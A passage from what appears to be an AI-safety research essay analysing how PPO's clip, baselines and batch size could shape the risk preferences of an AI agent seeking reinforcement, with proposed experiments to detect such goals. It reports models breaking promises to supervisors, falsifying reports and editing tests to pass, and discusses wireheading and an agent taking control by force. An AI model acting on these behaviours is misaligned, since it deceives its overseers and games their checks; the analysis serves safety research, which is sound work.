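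With one sample, training takes the sign of each outcome, and the expected reinforcement is the average of those signs. With many samples, training averages the outcomes first and takes the sign afterwards. For a gamble that usually loses a little and occasionally wins a lot, the average of the signs is negative and the sign of the average is positive. Between these extremes, the number of samples decides. As long as the batch holds no more than 40 samples of the gamble, a single success is enough to make their average positive:

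| Samples of the gamble in the batch | Chance of at least one success | Expected change in the gamble's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | −0.16 |
| 4 | 34% | −0.06 |
| 7 | 52% | +0.01 |
| 10 | 65% | +0.06 |
| 20 | 88% | +0.15 |
| 40 | 99% | +0.19 |

The safe answer gains 0.20 in every row, so the agent never strictly prefers the gamble. In a group of 16 answers to one prompt, about four would be gambles, and the agent would lose reinforcement by gambling. The agent would be indifferent only with far more answers than language model training usually collects for one prompt.

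The same effect occurs in signSGD, an optimization method that keeps only the sign of each gradient. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant*, Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018) give the example of a gradient that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9. Its average is 4.1, but its sign is usually negative, so the method tends to move the wrong way. They prove that the method converges even with small batches if the gradient noise is symmetric and has a single peak, and the noise they measured in an image classifier was close to that. The noise from a rare jackpot meets neither condition, but large batches fix the problem without them.

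Bernstein and colleagues also note that their method is a special case of Adam, with its running averages switched off. An optimizer close to that case could make a reinforcement-seeker avoid risk even if training took one step per batch and the clip never applied. Adam's usual settings average over many steps, which weakens this effect.

### Choices below the baseline

The reinforcement-seeker's preference for safety reverses when the sure option is bad. In the reverse of the example, the agent chooses between a certain advantage of −2 and a gamble with a 90% chance of an advantage of 1 and a 10% chance of −40. The gamble averages −3.1, so a return-seeker accepts the sure loss. But with one sample and very many small steps, the sure loss lowers the ratio by 0.20, while the gamble raises it by 0.16 on average, so the reinforcement-seeker gambles.

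An agent that doesn't care about reward past the clip boundary doesn't care about the size of a loss either, which may be the more worrying half of the result. In a coding task where the honest attempt looked likely to score below average, such an agent would prefer a shortcut that usually passes the tests and occasionally deletes the data.

Even with a flat curve, the agent still has reason to raise its chance of success. The wiki article *Mild optimization* describes an AI whose goal is fully met once one car is pink. It still prefers a 0.9999 probability of a pink car to 0.999, and may go to great lengths for the difference. Similarly, raising the chance of beating the baseline from 90% to 99% raises a reinforcement-seeker's expected change in ratio from 0.16 to 0.196. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that a sufficiently capable agent of this family might take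 control by force because that had become the most reliable way to secure even an outcome that takes few resources to provide.

### A likely action against a better one

Both options in the gamble started at a probability of 0.25. When the starting probabilities differ, a reinforcement-seeker can prefer the option with the lower reward even though neither is risky.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, analyse a simplified version of PPO that trains on one sample per round and moves the sampled action's probability to the clip boundary, so only the sign of the reward affects the update. In their example, the best action has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, a second action has a reward of 0.5 and a probability of 0.6, and a third has a reward of −50 and a probability of 0.2. After one round, the expected probability of the best action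 has dropped to 0.176, and by their calculation it is close to zero after six. The second action displaces the best one because the policy samples it three times as often and each sample adds 0.12 to its probability, compared with 0.04 for the best action. In their trials on this problem and a related one, about 30% of runs got stuck on an inferior action.

An agent that wanted the largest change in probability from its next action would choose the second action for the same reason. If it measured reinforcement as a ratio, it would be indifferent, because both actions become 20% more probable. The choice between two rewards past the boundary therefore depends on the unit in which the agent measures reinforcement as well as on the flat curve.

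### When the agent doesn't know where the boundary is

So far we have assumed the agent knows exactly how much advantage brings its action to the boundary. A real model is unlikely to know this exactly, because the amount depends on many details of the training run.

Suppose reinforcement rises in proportion to the advantage up to a threshold $T$ and is flat beyond it, and an action can gain at most 0.10. The agent thinks $T$ is equally likely to be 1, 10 or 100.

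| Advantage | Gain if $T=1$ | Gain if $T=10$ | Gain if $T=100$ | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.037 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Each of the three curves has a sharp corner, but their average bends in stages. With more possible thresholds the corners disappear, and the agent sees diminishing returns. The value of a little more advantage at any point is

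$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{0.10}{T}\ ;\ T > A\right]$$

which counts only the cases in which the threshold is still ahead. It never rises as the advantage grows, and it reaches zero only where the agent is certain that it has passed the boundary. An uncertain reinforcement-seeker therefore does have a reason to pursue reward past the true boundary, since it might not be past it. Going from an advantage of 10 to 100 is worth an expected 0.03 here, nearly as much as going from 1 to 10.

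Uncertainty about the threshold doesn't make the agent much more willing to gamble, though. With the same simplified curve below the baseline, it should take the gamble described earlier if the threshold is above 29 and the safe answer if the threshold is lower. But it can lose far more by gambling wrongly than by wrongly playing safe. If the threshold is 100, gambling gains only 0.0011 more than playing safe, because a batch that stays so far from the boundary hardly changes the policy. If the threshold is 1, gambling loses 0.18 relative to playing safe. An agent that thought these were the only two possibilities would have to be more than 99% sure of the higher threshold before it gambled. It would accept larger rewards when it had to give up little or nothing to get them, but still avoid gambles that are unlikely to succeed.

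### An agent with a bounded interest in return

An agent could behave this way without aiming at reinforcement. In a footnote for Redwood Research, Mallen allows for a return-seeker with little interest in very large returns. This agent maximizes the expected value of $u(\text{return})$, where $u$ rises with the return but has an upper limit, like an S-shaped curve or a straight line cut off at some height. It needs no notion of probabilities, ratios or updates, so it is arguably the simpler hypothesis.

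An old result in decision theory bears on whether anyone could tell the two agents apart. Bordley and LiCalzi (2000), in *Decision analysis using targets instead of utility functions*, compare a person who maximizes the expected value of a bounded utility function with one who maximizes the probability of reaching an uncertain target. They prove that the two make the same choices if the first person's utility for each outcome equals the probability that this outcome reaches the second person's target. If $T$ now stands for the target, this is

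$$U(x) = P(x \ge T)$$

With very many small steps, the reinforcement-seeker is a target-seeker whose target is the baseline, because its expected reinforcement from a single sample depends only on the probability that its reward exceeds the baseline. When it is unsure of the baseline, it makes the same choices as an agent with a smooth, bounded $u$.

The shape of that function depends on where the agent thinks the target is. If low targets are most likely, the curve bends downward everywhere and the agent always avoids risk. If the target is most likely to be near the present level, the curve is S-shaped, and the agent avoids risk when it expects to do better than that level and seeks risk when it expects to do worse. Bordley and LiCalzi point out that prospect theory, which describes how people choose, also uses an S-shaped curve for gains and losses.

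The equivalence holds only if the target is independent of the outcomes the agent is comparing. It can fail when the target depends on circumstances. In the paper's example, the same nominal return on a stock portfolio should be valued differently when inflation is high than when it is low. In training, the baseline is like inflation because it changes as the policy improves.

An agent that places no value on return above 10 would choose a sure return of 11 over an even chance of 8 or 14, because it values 14 no more than 11 and values 8 less. A reinforcement-seeker's choice between the same options depends on the baseline. At a baseline of 5, all three returns raise the ratio by the same amount, so it is indifferent. At a baseline of 12, the sure 11 lowers the ratio by 0.20, while the even chance leaves it unchanged on average, so it chooses the even chance. Changing the number of steps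 per batch would also distinguish the two agents, because it changes how reinforcement depends on return but not the return itself.

This works only if $u$ is fixed. If $u$ may depend on the baseline and the training settings as well as on the return, some version of it will always match every choice the reinforcement-seeker makes. Behaviour during training is also poor evidence on its own. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* observes that all the patterns of thought that do best under training motivate the same behaviour. An experimenter would have to change the baseline or the settings in a way the agent notices, so the test depends on what the agent can know about them.

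### Reinforcement over many rounds

All of these choices concern a single round. Mallen notes that some agents seeking influence could care only about the current step of selection, and others about everything through deployment. This horizon affects what an agent seeking reinforcement would choose, because the ratio starts again at 1 in every round.

An action whose probability starts at 0.01 and grows by a factor of 1.2 each round takes 22 rounds to pass 0.5. An agent that wants its action to become common therefore needs a positive advantage over many rounds, but the advantage shrinks as the baseline rises to reflect the reward.

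In a simple model, the baseline starts at 0 and closes half of the remaining gap to the action's reward after each round. A reward of 1 then gives advantages of 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. Suppose an advantage of 0.1 is just enough to reach the clip boundary. The advantage stays above that level through round 4 for a reward of 1, and through round 10 for a reward of 100. Counting only these rounds, the action's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.021 with a reward of 1, and to 0.062 with a reward of 100.

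In the first round the two rewards brought the same reinforcement, so an agent with a horizon of one round would have been indifferent between them. An agent with a longer horizon would get six more rounds of reinforcement from the larger reward. Each doubling of the reward adds one round, which raises the action's final probability by about 20%. The returns diminish steeply, but more reward never becomes useless. Keeping the advantage above 0.1 for all 22 rounds would require a reward of about 210,000.

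How much this matters depends on the baseline. In the model, the baseline reacts strongly to a single action, as an estimate does when it closely follows the latest outcomes. If the baseline is instead the policy's exact average and every other action earns 0, a rare action barely moves it. A reward of 1 then still has an advantage of 0.5 when the action's probability reaches 50%, so it can reach the clip boundary in all 22 rounds, and a reward of 100 would take just as many rounds.

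The moving baseline also complicates the proposal to satisfy such agents cheaply. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* suggests that developers could accommodate an AI that wants real weight updates, as long as it doesn't mind if the updated model never does important work. Computing the gradients would add about 70% to the cost of running the model. But if those updates subtract a learned baseline, a constant reward of 1 soon produces hardly any reinforcement. Developers would have to keep the baseline low, or the agent would want ever larger rewards.

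Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, examine how reinforcement can build up without limit. In their example, a model completes a sentence with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. The baseline always equals the last reward, and each update adds the full advantage to the chosen word's *logit*, the score from which the policy computes the word's probability. After "wedding" the baseline is 1, so "party" has an advantage of −0.5. Choosing "party" lowers the baseline to 0.5, so the next "wedding" has an advantage of +0.5. Each time the model switches from "wedding" to "party" and back, the gap between the two logits grows by 1, although the rewards never change.

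They apply this to an agent that can eat pizza for a reward of 10 or *wirehead*, meaning take direct control of its reward, for 100. It starts out wireheading 99% of the time, and training keeps strengthening that choice. The difference between 10 and 100 matters a great deal to a reinforcement-seeker with an unlimited horizon, because wireheading keeps becoming more likely at the expense of eating pizza. But training would push in the same direction with rewards of 10 and 11, because the direction ultimately depends on which reward is higher.

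Their update has no clip, which makes the example less realistic than it looks. The first wireheading reward adds 100 to a logit, after which the policy would practically never choose pizza again. The baseline would then stay at 100 and the reinforcement would stop. With PPO's clip and small steps, one bad outcome could lower the probability of pizza only from 0.01 to 0.008. The policy would still choose pizza occasionally, and reinforcement would keep accumulating. The upper clip wouldn't limit wireheading, because its probability is already 0.99 and can't rise enough to reach the boundary.

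In the comments on the post, one reader blamed a baseline that moves too fast and another blamed too little exploration. A fast baseline would explain the oscillation but not the accumulation. Even with an exact baseline, the advantage of "wedding" is 0.5 times the probability of "party". The "wedding" logit therefore keeps rising, though more and more slowly, as long as "party" has any probability left. Turner and Einhorn propose subtracting a separate estimate for each action instead. The total rise in each action's logit is then fixed, at 1 for "wedding" and 0.5 for "party". Under that rule, an agent that added up its reinforcement over all of training would value a reward of 100 ten times as much as a reward of 10, and would choose like a return-seeker. In their test on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, however, a small network trained this way gave inconsistent results, while PPO quickly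 found the best strategy.

### Different boundaries within one episode

The tokens in a language model's answer usually receive the same advantage, but the clip lets some gain more probability than others. In *BandPO*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose setting the limits according to a token's probability. They give the example of a token with probability 0.08, which can gain at most 0.016 in a round under the usual ratio limit of 1.2. A token at 0.9 has no effective upper limit.

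The best plan can therefore differ between the two tokens. Suppose an answer can end with a guaranteed advantage of 2, or with an advantage of 40 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise. Training takes many small steps that add up to the same total as ten steps of 0.1. The table shows how large $q$ must be for the gamble to be the better choice.

| What the choice is meant to maximize | Smallest $q$ at which the gamble is better |
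|---|---|
| Return | 7% |
| Reinforcement of a token at 0.9 | 28% |
| Reinforcement of a token at 0.08 | never, if there is any risk of −1 |

The token with probability 0.08 reaches its upper boundary with an advantage of 0.2 and its lower one with −0.3, so only the sign of the outcome affects it. For the token with probability 0.9, an advantage of 40 adds 0.080 to its probability, while an advantage of 2 adds only 0.016. If $q$ is 50%, an agent that chose each token for that token's own reinforcement would take the safe option at the rare token and the gamble at the common one, even within the same answer.

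This lends some support to Mallen's remark that clipping could put the incentives of different actions slightly in conflict. Unequal returns alone don't have this effect. Mallen's example is ordinary discounting with rewards at several steps, where each action has a different return, but the later choices that are best for the later actions are also best for the earlier ones. Clipping causes a conflict because it makes each token's reinforcement a different nonlinear function of the same outcome.

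When a rare token commits the answer to a plan, the cautious preference prevails, because that token usually comes first and the common tokens after it mostly carry the plan out. A model that already gambles nine times out of ten chooses its plan with a common token, so more reward still matters to that choice.

The conflict also depends on how training measures the change in probabilities. Huang and colleagues describe a variant of PPO that limits the difference between the new and old probabilities instead of their ratio, which would let a rare token's probability rise by as many percentage points as a common one's, up to the limit of 1. If an algorithm computes one ratio for the whole answer, training stops reinforcing all the tokens at the same moment. Mallen doubts that a model would work out separate interests for actions as small as single tokens, since it has so little computation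 for each one. The conflict is more plausible where an action is a larger unit, such as one step of a long task with its own ratio.

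## Judge whether training could produce such an agent, and test for it

A reinforcement-seeker's choices depend on training details that vary between runs. The obvious objection to premise 1 is that no model could track these details while working on a task, so none could pursue reinforcement as something distinct from reward.

### What the agent would have to know

To calculate exactly how far a reward will move an action's probability, an agent needs six inputs.

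| Input | What a model could know about it |
|---|---|
| Clip range | Papers and code give common values such as 0.2, but not the value its own developers chose. |
| Gradient steps per batch | Papers give typical values here too. |
| The action's own probability | The network computes this for each token as it chooses. For a plan that takes hundreds of tokens, the model would have to estimate how often it adopts such plans. |
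| Baseline | Experience can teach a model roughly how well it usually does on a type of task. |
| The other samples' rewards | The model can't know these during an episode. It could only guess from its usual success rate. |
| The optimizer's running averages | These are stored outside the network, and the model never sees them. |

A model doesn't observe its own updates, which change its weights but add nothing to its input, so it can't discover the clip range by watching a probability stop at 0.6. Developers couldn't do the exact calculation during the episode either, because the grader hasn't yet scored the rest of the batch.

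The objection therefore rules out an exact calculation, but a reinforcement-seeker could use a much simpler rule, such as "beat your usual score, and don't worry about by how much". This requires only the baseline, which is the easiest input to learn from experience. The other inputs determine whether the rule is right. For example, when training takes one small step per batch, a model that turned down the earlier gamble because it had read about PPO's clip would receive less reinforcement than a plain return-seeker.

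*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that the further a goal lies along the chain from action to influence, the more its success in training depends on how well the model understands its situation. Mallen's main example is a schemer that misjudges whether anyone is watching. A reinforcement-seeker has a milder version of this problem, because it must understand one more step than a return-seeker does.

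### Selection without representation

The best reply to the objection is that the model needn't know any of this. Mallen's definition of a seeker concerns only its choices. The later post for Redwood Research adds that a return-seeker needn't work out how to maximize return on every action, because most of that reasoning "can be cached". The model can act on habits that training has already shaped. A reinforcement-seeker could do the same. Training applies the clip to every sample whether or not the model knows about it, so the resulting habits may fit the boundary anyway.

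Something similar happened with an older, cruder kind of clipping in DQN, a DeepMind algorithm that learned to play Atari games. DQN cut every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings would work for all the games. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a pellet earns 25 points and eating a ghost can earn up to 1,600, but DQN counted each as 1. In *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) tested how this affected behaviour by training a later version of DQN on 57 games, first with the cap and then without it. For the uncapped training they used Pop-Art, a method that rescales the network's training targets to a standard size.

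The capped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the uncapped agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. The capped agent had no information about the cap, but it ignored the size of rewards because the numbers it learned from didn't include their size. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe the effect as optimizing how often rewards come instead of their sum.

Ignoring the size of rewards didn't always hurt. In Time Pilot, the uncapped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly, which earned many points and took it to the next level. The capped agent shot at anything that moved, and it scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to both agents planning only about a dozen seconds ahead. The uncapped agent did at least as well in 32 of the 57 games, and the median difference in score was only 0.4%. The capped version also limited the size of prediction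 errors, so the cap on rewards wasn't the only difference between the agents. But it would be hard to explain how differently they treated ghosts without the cap on rewards.

*Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that compressing large values, instead of capping them, became the dominant method in later Atari agents. Under compression, a larger reward still counts for more, but not by the full difference.

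### Why a cap on the ratio is different

A cap on reward removes information before the agent can learn from it. Suppose an agent can eat one ghost for 1,600 points or three pellets for 75 points in total. DQN caps each reward at 1, so the ghost is worth 1 and the three pellets are worth 3 in total. The agent will learn to choose the pellets, no matter how long it trains.

PPO's clip doesn't change the rewards. When the agent is equally likely to choose the ghost or the pellets, the baseline is 837.5, so the ghost has a positive advantage and the pellets a negative one. The probability ratio resets to 1 each round, so the clip slows the agent's shift toward the ghost but doesn't reverse it. The Atari result therefore supports the reply in general, because training produced an agent that ignored the size of rewards without representing the reason, but it doesn't show that PPO's clip would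 produce such an agent.

PPO's clip can have that effect when the large reward is rare. In the earlier example, the safe answer has an advantage of 2, and the gamble has an advantage of 40 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Here, each answer starts at a probability of 0.25, and each round trains on one sample. The step size times the number of steps is 0.08, which takes the safe answer about halfway to the clip boundary. The table gives the expected change in each answer's probability after the policy samples it. It uses the earlier one-logit formula, which treats all the other answers as one alternative. The steps are small enough that overshoot is negligible in the last two rows.

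| Training | Safe answer | Gamble for 40 | Gamble for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | +0.023 | +0.044 | +0.065 |
| Many small steps, no clip | +0.024 | +0.048 | +0.064 |
| Many small steps, clip at 0.8 and 1.2 | +0.024 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

Without the clip, training strengthens the gamble more than the safe answer, but with the clip it weakens the gamble, even when the jackpot is ten times larger. A pattern of thought that gambled for the higher average return would therefore lose influence to one that played safe. Mallen predicts this in a footnote, and the prediction holds in this set-up.

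However, the same training equally favours the return-seeker with a bounded interest in return and a model with a simple habit of avoiding long shots. If simpler patterns are more likely to form, such selection is better evidence for them than for an agent that seeks reinforcement.

### When selection can tell the goals apart

Training can favour a reinforcement-seeker over a return-seeker only where the two would act differently. That requires choices between a likely moderate reward and a rare large one, which training with rewards of 0 or 1 doesn't offer, and the clip must take effect in those choices. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026), the ratios stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 throughout training, so the clip almost never took effect. Such a run can't train a model to take the boundary into account, even by habit.

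The clip may also have little detectable effect when it is active. Chen and colleagues varied how tightly they clipped in experiments with random rewards, and the runs that improved reached about 70% accuracy on held-out problems at every setting. But random rewards don't offer a choice between a moderate reward and a rare large one, so these runs are better evidence about accuracy than about goals.

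The policy must also try the gamble often enough to win. If a gamble succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 90% chance that it never succeeds in 100 attempts. Training would then treat it like any other bad answer, with or without a clip. *The behavioral selection model* observes that many current models probably finish training without ever trying some exploits that would have earned more reward, so training can't reinforce those exploits.

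The pressure toward caution may also fade as the policy improves. In the example, the safe answer beats the baseline only because the policy gives a poor answer half the time. With the same payoffs and an accurate baseline, the safe answer scores above average only while poor answers are more than about a quarter as common as gambles. Below that level, training makes the safe answer less likely each time the policy gives it, and only failed gambles still push the policy toward caution.

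Even if such choices are common, training might produce a separate habit for each instead of one general goal. Mallen argues that variety favours general goals. In an unfamiliar environment, a model may have no suitable habit but still be able to work out what will score well, and training then strengthens the reasoning that helped it.

A toy calculation gives a sense of how much variety this might take. Suppose a model begins a fraction $p$ of its attempts by reasoning about reward, and those attempts succeed 90% of the time. The other attempts rely on skills specific to each environment, and their success rate $L$ starts at 50% and rises with practice. Reasoning about reward carries over fully between $n$ environments, while the specific skills don't carry over at all. If $u$ and $\ell$ are the logits of $p$ and $L$, and training follows the gradient of expected reward, then

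$$\frac{du}{dt} = n\,p(1-p)(0.9-L), \qquad \frac{d\ell}{dt} = (1-p)\,L(1-L)$$

In each environment, reasoning about reward has to spread before the skills specific to that environment catch up. If it starts in 1% of attempts, it needs about 60 or more environments to reach half of attempts in time. If it starts in 0.1%, it needs about 570. The exact numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern suggests that a rare way of thinking can become common if it is useful in enough different environments.

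This helps explain how training might produce an agent that seeks reward, but it is much less help in explaining one that seeks reinforcement. Reasoning about reward can be useful in any environment that gives reward, whereas reasoning about reinforcement adds something only where the two goals lead to different choices. If one environment in a hundred contains such a choice, the other ninety-nine favour both goals equally, and so would any more like them.

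### Evidence that models pursue reward

Some models do act on their beliefs about what training rewards. The most direct evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI. They used the method mentioned earlier, which gives two copies of a model opposite beliefs about its grader. The documents also described another party with the opposite preference to the grader's. For example, one copy might learn that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, while users prefer explicit loops. The other copy would learn the reverse. If both copies write in the style they think the grader prefers, it can't be because they think users want the same thing.

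The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party for every model. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader, possibly because the original model already did.

They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that didn't include safety training. At each stage, they made 36 copies with different beliefs and measured their coding style on 14 sets of tasks. Averaged over the tasks, the tendency to side with the grader grew during training, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set two of those parties against each other, the results changed much less over training, so later models weren't simply more responsive to documents in general.

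Two tasks tested honesty. In one, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it then needed to finish the job. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The other task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

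Two models that had learned to reward hack were also more sensitive to the grader than the original models. Redwood Research supplied both, and they had learned to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. In the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model. In the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

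The o3 result comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to get the documents to work reliably, so if another model showed no effect, that could mean that it didn't seek reward or that the documents had failed. But the growth during training is hard to dismiss, because they checked several other explanations and none fit. In a May 2026 post for Redwood Research, Mallen similarly describes the misbehaviour of current models in general as still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like that of an AI that aims to score well.

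These experiments don't show how much a model cares about the amount of reward, so we can't use them to distinguish the different seekers. None of them tests sensitivity to clipping, and no other published experiment seems to either. Premise 1 therefore has some support if it means that training can produce agents that pursue something close to reward, but none if it means that they pursue reinforcement in particular.

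### A test on small policies

A suitable test could use a very small network and the three answers from the earlier example (safe, gamble and poor). Each episode would show the network the payoffs and their chances, both of which would vary between episodes. Because the experimenter knows the payoffs, the code could compute an exact baseline instead of estimating it with a second network.

In the first part, the experimenter would train separate groups of policies, varying the number of steps per batch (one or many), the clip range (including no clip), whether normalization is used, and the size of the jackpot. If policies trained with many clipped steps gamble less than the others, the clip has changed which behaviour survives. This would be evidence for selection without representation, but it wouldn't show what the policies seek, because they might have learned to avoid gambles in general.

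The second part would test that. The network would also receive the baseline and the current training settings as inputs, and the code would follow those settings as they changed between rounds. After training, the experimenter would freeze the weights and present combinations of payoffs and settings that the network had never seen together. Only the stated settings would change between trials, so the seekers make different predictions:

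| Change in the inputs | Return-seeker | Return-seeker with a fixed ceiling | Reinforcement-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackpot rises from 40 to 400, with many clipped steps | Gambles more readily | No change once the jackpot is above its ceiling | Plays safe in both cases |
| Many clipped steps become one step of the same total size | No change | No change | Switches from safe to gamble |
| The clip is absent, with many small steps | No change | No change | Switches from safe to gamble |
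| Code normalizes advantages in groups of eight, with one step | No change | No change | Jackpot size almost stops mattering |

An influence-seeker would choose like the reinforcement-seeker here, because only training affects its influence. A policy with a fixed habit of avoiding gambles wouldn't respond to any of these changes. The experimenter could distinguish this policy from a return-seeker with a ceiling by lowering the safe answer's payoff until the return-seeker would switch to gambling, since the policy with the habit would still choose the safe answer.

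A positive result could show only that training can produce a reinforcement-seeker, not that ordinary training does, because the experiment gives the network information that a language model rarely has. A negative result would be more informative about premise 1. If a policy doesn't learn to track reinforcement even when its input includes the settings, a model without that information seems unlikely to do so.

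### What could spoil the test

Changing the jackpot's size also changes how hard the task is to learn. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports that A2C, an algorithm without PPO's clip, scored 0.993 on a simple game. Multiplying every reward by 1,000 cut the score to 0.002, and adding Pop-Art brought it back to 0.996. A policy that ignores a jackpot of 400 might therefore have failed to learn, rather than reached a clip boundary. The exact baseline removes one source of this problem, because a second network no longer has to learn very large values. Very large advantages could still destabilise the policy, so the experimenter should check that each policy can learn simple choices with payoffs of the same size.

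The clip range also affects exploration. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that the lower limit makes a language model's choices more varied and the upper limit makes them less varied, even when rewards are random. Changing the clip range may therefore change how often a policy tries the gamble, and so how many jackpots it gets. To separate this from an effect on reinforcement, the experimenter could start from the same saved policy for every clip range, train on the same samples, and compare the results after one round.

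A very tight clip range can also stop learning almost entirely. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation* (2025) trained a simulated robot to find objects, and learning stagnated when the clip range was reduced from 0.2 to 0.001. Policies trained with different clip ranges are therefore easier to compare at similar levels of skill than after the same number of training rounds.

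If updates overshoot the clip boundary, a larger jackpot would still bring more reinforcement, which could hide the clip's effect. The experimenter should use small steps without momentum and record each ratio after the last update, since ordinary logs don't include that update's effect.

Reinforcement also levels off because a probability can't rise above 1. In the table of expected changes, raising the jackpot from 40 to 400 adds only about 0.02 even without a clip, because a successful gamble already brings the answer's probability close to 1. Indifference to the jackpot's size is therefore weak evidence on its own. A policy that switches from the gamble to the safe answer when the clip is the only change would be better evidence.

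### Extending the test to language models

Language models already have preferences about risk, so a model may decline a gamble simply because it is cautious. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) ranked six models from most to least cautious on three tasks, and five of them moved by at most one place between tasks. Developers can also change these preferences deliberately. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training on written descriptions of a character changed models' answers to questions about risk far more than its comparison methods did.

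A test based on Højmark and colleagues' method might avoid this problem. Two copies of one model would read documents that describe the same rewards but different training algorithms. One copy would read that clipping stops every good answer at the same probability, however high its reward, and the other would read that each increase in reward makes the answer more probable. Both copies would then do tasks that look like training, in which they choose between safe answers and gambles.

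The copies would start with the same attitude to risk, so that attitude couldn't explain a difference between them. A return-seeker would make the same choices after reading either set of documents, while a reinforcement-seeker would gamble more after reading the second. The documents would have to avoid suggesting that developers prefer caution, or a model that wanted to please its developers would respond as a reinforcement-seeker would. They should also describe how training works without showing how a model behaves, as Højmark and colleagues' documents did, because otherwise the copies could imitate that behaviour.
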